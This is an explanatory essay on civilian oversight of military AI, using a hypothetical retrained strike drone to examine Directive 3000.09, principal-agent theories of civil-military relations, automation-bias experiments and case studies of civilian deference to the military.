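# Where military AI expertise sits and who can oversee it

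## Who oversees military AI and where its experts work

Civilian control of the military means that elected and appointed officials, rather than officers, decide what the armed forces may do. In the United States those officials are the president, the defence secretary and other appointees, and Congress. Armed forces use AI software to sort intelligence, suggest targets and guide weapons, and some weapons can pick a target and attack it with no further human decision. AI makes civilian control harder in practice because the officials who have to set limits on such systems can seldom judge the software without help. The people who can judge it may serve in the military, or work in a civilian office of the defence ministry or for the company that built it.

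In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a military service has an attack drone that finds and strikes armoured vehicles on its own inside a set area. A senior civilian official approved it last year. The manufacturer has since retrained the drone's image-recognition software on footage from a new region, and the service asks the same official to approve it again. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires new approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the old ones and so take it outside what the reviewers approved.

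Before signing, the official needs to know what footage was used in the retraining and who labelled it, what mistakes the old and new versions make, and whether testers repeated the trials or reused last year's results. It would also help to know whether the old version can be restored if the new one malfunctions. The manufacturer's engineers know about the data, and the service's programme office knows why it wanted the change. Testers hold the trial results, lawyers can say whether the weapon still complies with the law of war, and operators know what their screen shows in the seconds before a strike. Most of these people work outside the official's office, and the two parties who know most, the manufacturer and the programme office, both want the official to sign.

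### Four steps of oversight

Oversight means finding out what a military system does, checking the account given of it, and being able to change or stop it. For the official with the drone, that comes to four steps:

1. Knowing that a question exists. Somebody has to tell the official that the software changed and that the change matters.
2. Getting an answer. The people who know have to hand over what they know, in a form the official can use.
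3. Checking it. Somebody who did not write the answer has to be able to test whether it is true.
4. Being able to refuse. The official needs the power to say no, or to stop the drone later, and has to be able to live with the consequences.

Expertise matters before any senior review, because whoever decides that a retrained model does not "substantially differ" from the old one also decides that no senior civilian will review it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the rule works, someone in government will know about the retraining, but that person could be a programme manager who sees no reason to tell senior officials.

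Refusal is the exception because it requires no technical knowledge. An official who cannot check the answers can still reject every weapon, but cannot tell a sound one from a bad one. Refusal also does more harm during a war if the service has no other drone.

The political scientist Risa Brooks likewise treats civilian control as a process, in which elected leaders, their staffs and civil servants routinely scrutinise military plans and operations. In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, Brooks points out that open disobedience is rare in democratic armed forces, so obedience is a poor measure of control. On this view, officers may carry out every order and still escape supervision if the people giving the orders do not know what to ask.

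### Expertise, access and authority

An overseer may have expertise, access or authority, and can have any one of them without the others. Expertise is the ability to judge how an AI system was built, how it will behave and how it may fail. Access is the ability to examine the system itself, its data and its test records. Authority is the right to decide what happens to the system.

Academic researchers often have expertise in military AI but lack access to details of the systems. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) surveyed the kinds of AI that armed forces use, from systems that nominate targets to software that controls swarms. Because governments keep many design details secret, the researchers had to fill some gaps with what they call educated guesswork.

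The Defense Department is an example of an institution that has access to AI systems but may lack the expertise to judge them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. In an October 2026 review, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO again asked for action on staffing, this time for the people who are to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

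Congress can forbid a weapon or cut off its funding, but Brooks notes a persistent concern that the staffs of its armed services committees are overburdened or lack the expertise to help members use that power.

Having both expertise and access also does not give an organization authority over military AI. The AI company Anthropic has expertise in its own model and access to it. In early 2026 it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the model's use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented. Anthropic could turn down a contract, but it had no right to decide what the armed forces do.

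### The operator's control is a different matter

Much writing on military AI uses "oversight" to mean the control a soldier has over a particular weapon. The Cove, an Australian Army website, records the phrases "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These are standards for the people who build, command and fire weapons, while civilian oversight concerns the institution those people belong to.

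Human control of a weapon and civilian oversight of the military can each exist without the other. A drone that fires only when a sergeant presses a button is under close human control, even if civilian leaders have never heard of the unit that flies it. A defence secretary might also approve a fully autonomous weapon after reading every test report and twice sending the weapon back. Civilian oversight would then have worked as intended, although no operator would control the weapon's individual strikes.

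### What makes a weapon autonomous, and why retraining matters

Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which don't need that person's approval to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model. The weapon may still track targets, rank them and time the shot.

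A weapon's classification depends heavily on the word "intended". The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), it could plausibly count as autonomous, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. So the Altius reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous weapon, by design and by procedure. A change of procedure or software settings could move such a drone into the autonomous category, and an official inspecting it would see no difference. Even a stable procedure leaves hard cases. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may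 then search for the individual tanks.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets across many drones. It proposes that this software should itself count as a weapon under the directive. The proposal goes beyond current practice, but it follows the directive's own definition, which is based on what a system does and doesn't mention what it is made of. If the paper is right, officials may have to approve software on its own, separately from any aircraft.

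Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Engineers can specify the features of a radar signal in advance, and a weapon built around them behaves the same way until somebody rebuilds it, so one good set of trials stays informative for years. Hand-written software is almost as easy to assess, since an inspector can compare the old and new versions line by line.

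Trained software has no such line to read. Training runs large numbers of labelled images through a model and adjusts its numerical settings, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Retraining on new footage changes many of those settings at once, including some that affect cases nobody meant to change. Trials done before retraining therefore don't establish how the updated model will perform.

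To see how this can affect the official's file, suppose testers use 1,000 images, 900 of armoured vehicles and 100 of civilian trucks.

| | Armoured vehicles missed (of 900) | Trucks taken for armour (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 60 | 2 | 93.8% |
| After retraining | 20 | 10 | 97.0% |

The summary page would correctly show that accuracy rose by about three points, but not that the system is now five times as likely to mistake a civilian truck for a target. To find that out, the official has to know to ask for errors by type of object. The official then has to ask whether 100 trucks are a large enough sample, and whether they look like the trucks in the region where the drone will fly.

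The question also recurs, because every update may restart the four steps. Wood and colleagues count the ability to retrain in changing conditions as an advantage of data-trained systems, and the directive calls for tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. There are good military reasons for this, since an enemy can make a model useless by changing camouflage. But if a civilian office takes three months over each update, it will either delay the drone or no longer be consulted.

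### Where the experts work, and for whom

The engineer who would spot the problem with the trucks could work in any of three places. In the uniformed services, the engineer is subject to orders and depends on the service for promotion. In a civilian defence office, the engineer is an official under the ministry's political head. At a contractor, the engineer answers to an employer, and the government gets the information that the contract or the law entitles it to, plus whatever the company volunteers.

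The overseers also differ. A defence secretary can give orders to the whole department but has very little time for any one drone. Civilian officials below the secretary have more time and see more of the paperwork. They supervise the armed forces on the secretary's behalf, while the secretary and Congress supervise them. Congress is outside the department and often has to pass a law just to learn that a question exists. For example, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 has a section on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an archive of AI laws. Moving an expert into a civilian defence office may therefore make the expert's knowledge easier for the secretary to get, but not for Congress.

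The American bodies have changed names and places a good deal. Since September 2025 the Defense Department has also used the name Department of War, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025) describes as a secondary title. The department's central civilian office for AI, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, in an announcement that Newsroom America carried; most of the record still uses the older name. As of December 2026 the main bodies are these:

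| Body | Kind | Part in overseeing autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| President | Elected civilian | Sets policy; ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026 |
| Defence secretary and deputy | Civilian appointees | Run the department; the deputy can waive senior review in urgent cases |
| Under secretaries for policy, research and engineering, and acquisition and sustainment | Civilian appointees | Policy approves both before development and before fielding, joined by research at the earlier stage and acquisition at the later |
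| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Serving officer | Approves at both stages alongside the under secretaries |
| CDAO (Super Intelligence Office) | Civilian defence office | Issues guidance on AI and on how to test it in weapons |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Civilian defence office | Oversees testing under realistic conditions |
| Military services and combatant commands | Mainly uniformed | Services develop and test the weapons; commands use them |
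| Congress, with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service | Legislature and its staff | Makes law, votes money, holds hearings, commissions audits |

The CDAO has reported through the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025, a change that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls an effective demotion. Newer bodies focus on drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, created in late 2025, works across the services. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems in mid-2026. An Autonomous Warfare Command is still being planned and is due to begin operations in October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

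### The question

Suppose the twenty engineers who understand the retrained drone leave the manufacturer and either take jobs in a civilian office of the Pentagon or join the military. Their knowledge and the drone stay the same. Does the move change which of the four steps civilian leaders can take?

Moving engineers from a drone manufacturer into the military might affect oversight. They could come under a new duty to report retraining, lose access to the manufacturer's data, or find that their new commander wants the drone even more than their old employer did. The move may also change very little, and what matters may instead be how many such experts the government can call on and whether anyone listens to them. Real reorganisations make it hard to tell, because a ministry that sets up an AI office usually hires people for it too, which changes how much expertise the ministry has as well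 as where that expertise sits.

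## How a gap in expertise weakens an overseer

If the civilian official who signs can safely leave technical matters to the military, it doesn't matter much where the drone's engineers work. Three American scholars have given different accounts of what civilians need to know. Samuel Huntington thought civilians should leave military matters to officers. Eliot Cohen thinks they should ask questions about everything, and Peter Feaver treats officers as agents who need watching. None of them developed his theory with AI in mind, but each theory implies something about how much an overseer of AI has to understand.

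### Huntington: leave it to the officers

An army strong enough to defend a country is also strong enough to seize it. Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) proposed a bargain to deal with this, called "objective control". Civilians give officers autonomy in military affairs, and in return officers stay out of politics and obey whoever legitimately holds power. Under this division of labour, as Brooks describes it, civilians decide when to use force and for what ends, and officers, as experts in the "management of violence", plan and run the operations. Civilians state their goals, officers come back with options, and the two sides have little else to discuss.

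On this account, civilians need very little technical knowledge. That appeals to an official with dozens of systems to approve and no engineers on staff. It also protects soldiers from uninformed political interference, which many American officers blame for the defeat in Vietnam.

The retrained drone fits the bargain badly. In an article that the National Defense University gives senior officers to read, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn summarise Huntington's division. Civilians decide which weapons to buy, and officers settle issues that centre on "weapons, operations, and tactics". Retraining the drone falls on both sides of that line, because it changes what the civilians bought and is also a tactical adjustment to a new region. Feaver and Kohn argue that the line isn't fixed and that civilians may draw it wherever they choose. But an official can't draw it sensibly without knowing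 that retraining may change how the drone treats trucks.

Huntington also counted only officers as members of the military profession, and the bargain relies on their professional ethic. The manufacturer's engineers are outside that profession, but leaving the drone to "the professionals" would in practice mean leaving much of it to their company.

The historical record also counts against the theory. In *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Owens (2003) reports Feaver's finding that, by many of Huntington's indicators, American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War. They habitually intruded in military affairs, yet the United States prevailed.

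### Cohen: ask about everything

Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) studies four wartime leaders: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. Cohen told PBS NewsHour that none of them really dictated to their generals, but all were willing to ask about anything, including small details. Ashbrook Center's *It is Always Right to Probe* gives Cohen's name for this, "an unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the final word. Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations* notes that Cohen thinks it almost always folly for a politician to dictate military action. He claims that civilians should be able to question any part of military activity.

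One of Cohen's examples resembles the drone case. In January 1941 Churchill received a report on an exercise in which a German invasion of Britain had gone well for the Germans. He asked how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the enemy, what losses they had assumed, and where the invaders got their fuel. The answers mattered because the war cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home. Churchill didn't have to be a naval planner to ask about fuel, but he did have to know that an exercise's result depends on its assumptions. The drone's 97% accuracy likewise depends on which images the testers chose.

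This kind of questioning probably takes more than common sense when it concerns trained software. Cohen points out that Lincoln, who had served for about a month and seen no combat, managed by asking very basic questions, and concludes that even an average leader with enough common sense could do the same. With a drone, common sense would lead the official to ask what it hits by mistake, but would not show whether 100 trucks make a large enough sample or whether an answer full of statistics had avoided the question.

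Churchill also had experts who disagreed with each other. British bomber commanders wanted to use "Window", a method of deceiving German radar, to reduce their losses. Air defence commanders objected that the Germans would copy it and use it against British cities. The decision reached Churchill because the air force couldn't agree. In the drone case, the manufacturer and the programme office both want the approval, so the official gets no such warning. Cohen's method works much better when somebody with technical knowledge has a reason to object.

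### Feaver: watch the agent

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) borrows the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about the task and may want something different. Economists call this gap in knowledge information asymmetry. *Agency Theory*, an article that applies Feaver's ideas to African states, compares civilian leaders to a car owner at a garage who can't tell what is wrong with the car and has to rely on a mechanic who earns more from a bigger repair.

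In Feaver's terms, an agent who diligently does what the principal wants is "working", and one who does not is "shirking". Officers who energetically pursue a goal of their own are therefore shirking, as are those who stall, leak to the press or exaggerate the cost of an operation they want to avoid. If the official wanted new trials of the drone but its programme office reuses last year's to get the weapon to the front sooner, the office is shirking, however much effort its staff put in.

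Feaver divides what civilians want from the military into functional and relational goals. The functional goals are that the military does what civilians asked, makes a full effort and is competent to do the task. The relational goals concern who is in charge, and one of them is that civilians should decide which decisions to leave to the military. A programme manager who rules that the retrained software does not "substantially differ" from the old version may have made that choice for civilians.

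Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and they monitor it less closely when doing so is harder. Officers then weigh whether civilians would notice shirking and whether they would punish it. Unlike standard economic models, Feaver's does not take punishment for granted, because politicians can be too weak to punish a popular general.

Owens gives two of Feaver's examples. President Truman, though unpopular, dismissed General MacArthur, a hero, and for much of the Cold War officers expected to be punished for shirking. In the 1990s civilians monitored the military closely, but officers expected little punishment from President Clinton, and shirking increased. Civilian and military preferences had also moved further apart, so punishment is only part of Feaver's explanation. Officers' sense of honour also keeps many of them working when they could get away with shirking.

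Under the theory, civilians need enough knowledge to notice when an agent has departed from their wishes, but they need not be wiser than their officers. Feaver writes that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong". An official who knows about the truck errors and approves the drone anyway is exercising that right, but if somebody left those errors out of the summary, the official never decided to accept them.

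### The model in numbers

What follows is a simplified version of Feaver's model, with invented numbers. An agent gains *g* by departing from instructions. The overseer detects the departure with probability *d*, and the agent then pays a penalty *s*. An agent that cares only about these quantities departs when

*g* > *d* × *s*

An overseer detects a problem only if it looks and recognises what it sees. If it looks with probability *l*, and recognises the problem with probability *r* once it has looked, then the probability of detection is *d* = *l* × *r*. A lack of expertise lowers *r*.

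Suppose the programme office gains 2 by reusing old trials and loses 10 if the official finds out.

| Official | Chance of looking | Chance of recognising | Expected penalty | Result when the gain is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, reads half the files | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | Office complies |
| Lay, reads half the files | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | Office departs |
| Lay, reads every file | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2 | Office has nothing to gain or lose |

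The expert and the first lay official have the same legal powers and open the same number of files, but only the expert deters the office. Reading more files would not solve the lay official's problem, because even reading all of them would only make the office indifferent between departing and complying. If the official's chance of recognizing a departure fell below 0.2, the office would gain from departing even if the official read every file.

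The lay official could threaten a bigger penalty instead. With half the files read and recognition at 0.2, any penalty above 20 would be enough. But an official who can't recognise a bad file may also see faults in a good one. If *f* is the chance of wrongly finding fault with an honest file, an honest office risks punishment too, and the agent departs when

*g* > *l* × *s* × (*r* − *f*)

If the expert in the table, whose recognition is 0.8, also faulted half of all honest files, the right-hand side would fall to 0.5 × 10 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 1.5, and the office would depart. General suspicion can't replace expertise, because an official who faults good and bad files equally often deters nobody, whatever the penalty.

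These sums hold only if punishment always follows detection, and Feaver warns against assuming that it does. If officials punished only half of what they detected, the expert's expected penalty would drop from 4 to 2. The sums also depend on leaders using the expert advice they have access to, which the scholars Friend and Weiner have questioned.

Honest agents can leave an overseer badly informed as well. The official seldom hears from the engineer who retrained the drone. The company reports to the programme office, which reports to the service's headquarters, which reports to the official. If each report is accurate with probability 0.8, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A fourth report would lower it to about 0.41.

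This calculation assumes that mistakes occur independently and that nobody corrects them. If all three reports were wrong about the same files, the figure would stay at 0.8. If a knowledgeable reader at the end caught and fixed half of the faulty accounts, it would rise from 0.51 to about 0.76. The location of experts could matter even if their knowledge stayed the same, because an engineer down the corridor from the official can explain the retraining in person rather than through reports.

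### Hidden knowledge and shared ignorance

The model assumes that the agent knows the truth and may conceal it, but with AI the agent often doesn't know. The programme office may not know how the retrained drone treats trucks in the new region, and the manufacturer may not know either.

Shared ignorance is likely to be common in military AI. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI depends on plentiful data and frequent opportunities to train, while war is rare and unpredictable. A system's success in commerce may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in combat. Commercial AI has improved greatly since Lindsay wrote, but developers still have no data from future wars.

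The official might see the same summary page whether information was withheld or never existed. If testers found that the new software mistakes one truck in ten for armour and left this out, the official can uncover it by demanding the full results, protecting whoever reports the omission, or asking a rival expert. If nobody has any images of trucks from the new region, there is nothing to disclose, and the official can instead order trials, restrict the drone to areas without civilian traffic, or wait.

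Feaver lists the agent's competence among the things civilians want, so the theory allows for an agent that doesn't know what it is doing. But the penalties that the model relies on help much less with ignorance, because a threat can't make an office report something that nobody has found out. Penalties may even make the ignorance worse, since an office that expects punishment for concealing bad results has a reason not to run the test that would produce them.

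The official needs expertise to tell the two situations apart, because doing so requires knowing which tests a careful developer would have run. If civilian leaders moved the twenty engineers into a Pentagon office, the move might reveal a fault that the engineers know about but their employer has kept quiet. If nobody knows how the drone behaves in the new region, the engineers will not know after the move either, but they could still help the official considerably by identifying which trials are missing.

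### Does AI widen the gap?

*Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (Brooks, War on the Rocks, 2018) forecast that AI would widen the gap in knowledge between officers and civilian leaders. Explaining why a machine had produced an output would become harder, so civilians would struggle to test military arguments that relied on one. Officers would have new opportunities to shirk, civilians would have more reason to fear that officers were hiding behind the technology, and trust between the two would matter more. Brooks also expected that political appointees would need technical training to oversee the military effectively.

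The forecast looks right about the difficulty, but it is less clear that officers will gain. It assumes they will understand the machines better than civilians do, and trained software may be opaque to both. War on the Rocks also noted that the military would have to work closely with technology firms, and that distinctively military expertise might shrink as a result. If so, the wider gap may be between suppliers and the government, including both officers and civilian officials. That gap would be hard to close if, as some research on contractors claims, the most capable outside experts are also the hardest to control.

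Technology can also help the overseer. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, considered the new monitoring tools available to civilian leaders. They expected officers who felt they were losing autonomy to bargain more over the resources a president commits to a crisis. AI could extend this monitoring, since a drone can store every image it classifies for an inspector to review later. In the simplified model, such records raise the chance that the overseer looks, but they do little for the chance of recognition unless someone on the civilian side can interpret them.

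### What a little knowledge of AI does

A short course, the obvious remedy for appointees who need technical training, may not immediately make them better judges. People who work with automated advice can rely on a system more than its reliability justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice despite evidence that it is good (algorithm aversion).

Trusting an automated system too much or too little can be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot missile system, which killed three people. They attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the opposite error. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down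 an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,016 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured.

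In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also asked participants how familiar they were with AI and what experience they had with it, and gave them two factual questions about it.

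People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after receiving the algorithm's suggestion. The table gives the probabilities Horowitz and Kahn estimated from their statistical model.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
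| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short course might make officials more willing to accept a machine's answer but not much better at judging it.

The evidence for this is suggestive but fairly weak. Changing an answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so some of the rise comes from people sensibly accepting a correction. The combined measure moves by only five points between its lowest score and its peak. The evidence for the fall at the top is weaker still, because only 25 people got both factual questions fully right. The 16% for the combined measure appears to be a prediction for a perfect score of 1.0, but the highest actual score was 0.86. At 0.86, the published coefficients imply about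 19%, close to the figure for complete beginners.

More knowledge of AI seems to have improved some people's decisions. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background used the algorithm's advice accurately about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most background.

In a May 2025 follow-up, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The two groups failed to act on correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%), though that measure can't distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

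The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but this does not seem to explain the difference. In a regression that also controlled for practice scores, age and sex, being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice, but AI background did not. The difference may come from military training, the kind of person who goes to West Point, or the timing of the public's survey, which took place in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use.

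The cadets also paid more attention to testing than the public did. Across AI and human advisers, they changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's two figures were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A habit of asking how well a system has been tested may help an overseer more than general knowledge of AI. The comparison with the drone official is loose, since the cadets had seconds to identify an aircraft and the official has a file, a staff and several weeks. But the experiment told the cadets whether the adviser was well tested, and the official has to work that out from the file.

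## Whether civilian leaders use independent advice when they have it

Suppose the official with the drone hires an engineer who answers to nobody else. The engineer reads the full trial results and reports that the new software mistakes one civilian truck in ten for armour. In Feaver's theory this should help a good deal, because agents behave better when they expect their overseer to notice problems. But the official still has to act on the report. The service wants the drone, its generals may say so to Congress, and the official may decide that opposing them isn't worthwhile.

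Friend and Weiner (2022) argue in *Principals with Agency* that American civilian leaders often defer to the military in this way, adopting its judgment in place of their own, whether or not they have other experts to ask. If they are right, moving the drone's twenty engineers into a Pentagon office could leave officials better informed but change few of their decisions.

### Three disputes the military won

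Friend and Weiner chose three policy areas that differ in who held the expertise. If civilians defer because they have nobody else to ask, they should have deferred on special operations, where the military had a near-monopoly on expertise, and deferred less often on cyber operations and nuclear weapons.

| Policy area | Who had expertise | What civilians wanted at first | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
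| Special operations, under Reagan and George W. Bush | Almost entirely the military | Reagan's defence secretary wanted these forces to support conventional ones; Bush's had no firm view | A separate command, then an independent counterterrorism role |
| Cyber operations, under George W. Bush and Obama | The military, civilian agencies and companies | Defence and resilience | Offensive operations |
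| Nuclear weapons, under Obama | The military, White House staff and outside researchers | Less reliance on nuclear weapons | Few lasting changes |

Special operations forces are small units that carry out raids and rescues. They suffered 68% of the American combat deaths in the 1983 invasion of Grenada, and Congress wanted to know why. Serving and retired special operators gave congressional staff much of the information and many of the ideas for a new law, which created US Special Operations Command over the objections of the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Congress also added a civilian office to oversee the command, but the office depended on the command for information and became the command's advocate with the defence secretary. Donald Rumsfeld knew little about these forces when he returned as defence secretary. After the attacks of September 2001, he came to see them as the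 country's counterterrorism force, much the way their raiding units saw themselves.

The military's top leaders had wanted special operators to remain an adjunct to conventional forces, so Congress sided with one group of officers against another. Because some officers would have got their way whatever civilians decided, it is a little odd to call Congress's decision deference to "the military".

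The nuclear case is clearer because President Obama said what he wanted. In Prague in April 2009 he called for a world without nuclear weapons, and his administration then reviewed nuclear policy three times. In the first review Obama rejected a traditional draft, and an official who had written a doctoral thesis on cutting nuclear arsenals took over the drafting. Obama also leaned towards promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the general in charge of nuclear forces opposed this, and he settled for vaguer wording.

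For the second review, which began in 2011, the White House changed its method. In an earlier review of Afghanistan policy, the military had offered the president several options, but only the one it favoured was obviously suitable. This time White House staff named specific numbers of warheads and asked the Joint Staff what each would mean for targeting. The Joint Staff was reluctant to do the analysis, but eventually found that the United States could cover every necessary target with fewer warheads than the 1,550 its treaty with Russia allowed. The service chiefs still refused to endorse cuts publicly unless Russia made them too, and Obama made none. In 2016 he reconsidered a no-first-use policy and considered a smaller force of land-based missiles, but adopted neither.

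In the targeting review, the White House knew what to ask, had people who could challenge the answer, and got an analysis that supported the president. He still did not overrule the chiefs, so independent expertise was not sufficient.

### Why a president might give way

Friend and Weiner cite the journalist Fred Kaplan's report that Obama feared losing the chiefs' support for other changes he had in mind. They also give more general reasons why politicians follow military advice. Politicians who do so can share the blame if things go wrong. The military's endorsement also helps them win arguments with other politicians, since the public tends to trust the military more than civilian leaders on the use of force. Brooks notes that the military has been at or near the top of Gallup's polls on confidence in American institutions since the 1990s. Yet in a 2023 Army survey, half of respondents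 said they knew little or nothing about military service.

Politicians may also defer to the military because they trust it and would rather spend their time on something else, as many members of Congress did on special operations. Friend and Weiner treat the military's political clout as the most likely reason for deference, but they set out to rule out a lack of other advice as the cause, and they are more confident about that. They conclude that "civilian control is limited not by structure, but by choice", and that reformers should worry less about adding advisers and more about the military's clout.

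The 2016 review fits this explanation less well. The secretaries of defence, energy and state, all civilians, opposed a no-first-use policy, and allies were nervous about it. Kaplan reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played a minor role in the decisive meeting. A president who gives way to three cabinet members and American allies isn't obviously deferring to generals. Friend and Weiner reply that Obama had overruled these cabinet officials on other matters, for example by cutting the defence budget against the wishes of Robert Gates, then defence secretary. But their examples involve Gates, Hillary Clinton and the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and leave out Ash Carter and John Kerry, who ran the defence and state departments in 2016.

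It is also uncertain how far a study of presidents applies to a drone approval. Few voters will hear about a software update, so refusing one is probably less politically risky for an official than defying the Joint Chiefs on nuclear weapons. Inattention could be a bigger problem at this level, because a busy official has little to gain from reading the engineer's report.

### What Cyber Command did to the information

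The George W. Bush administration thought of cyberspace mainly as something to protect. Its 2003 strategy used the words "vulnerability" or "vulnerabilities" more than 100 times, and it gave the lead to the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian agency that worked closely with companies. In 2006 the Joint Staff instead described cyberspace as a domain of military operations, like land or sea, and stressed the advantages of attacking. In a 2008 directive, Bush limited the military to defending its own networks.

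Later that year, spying software got into classified systems at an American base in the Middle East. Officers, especially some who had worked at the National Security Agency, lobbied for a military command for cyber operations, and Gates agreed to set one up. He placed Cyber Command alongside the agency, which employed the government's leading experts in computer spying, and put one officer in charge of both. According to Friend and Weiner, this "enormously expanded the military's control over the information" that the government produced and collected about cyberspace.

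Civilian agencies and companies kept their expertise in protecting networks, but attacking other countries' networks became a separate and highly classified subject, which the command knew the most about. Presidents therefore had as many cyber advisers as before, but fewer who could check a proposal for an attack. An expert at Homeland Security who knows a great deal about protecting power stations may still be unable to say whether an American attack would spread beyond its target if nobody will show them the plan.

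This partly counts against Friend and Weiner's conclusion. They treat cyber policy as an area where civilians had rival sources of advice, but policy on offensive cyber operations had started to resemble policy on special operations. They list greater military control over information among the conditions for the change in policy, and they say civilians were especially likely to adopt the military's preferences once it had built an institution around its own expertise. Where the experts worked seems to have mattered, at least because it affected who else could give informed advice.

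But the timing helps their case. Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States has never admitted using, destroyed centrifuges at Iranian nuclear sites in the summer of 2009, around the time Gates was setting up the command. Whoever planned the attack must have begun before Cyber Command had any information to control. News reports from Obama's first term also described the State and Justice Departments and the CIA resisting military action in cyberspace, so the president could still hear objections. Gates, who chose to create the command, was also a civilian.

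Most of the internal debate is still secret, so any conclusion is tentative. Civilian leaders probably turned to offensive operations for their own reasons, such as more aggressive hacking by other states, and the new command then made it harder for outsiders to argue against further operations. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could have a similar effect if it ends up holding most of the records on how autonomous weapons perform.

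### How much three cases can prove

Friend and Weiner selected cases in which administrations ended up siding with the military. These cases show that independent advice doesn't guarantee that civilians prevail, but they can't show whether it makes civilians prevail more often.

Friend and Weiner's claim that more sources of expertise are unlikely to strengthen civilian control goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge that civilians have overruled the military on budgets, on leaving Afghanistan and on who may serve. Cases in which the military prevailed over civilians who had their own experts don't show that the experts made no difference. Suppose, in a hypothetical 100 disputes, that civilians win 30 of the 50 in which they have their own experts and 5 of the 50 in which they have none. Independent advice has raised their success rate from 10% to 60%, but a researcher who studied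 only military victories would still find 20 in which civilians had experts.

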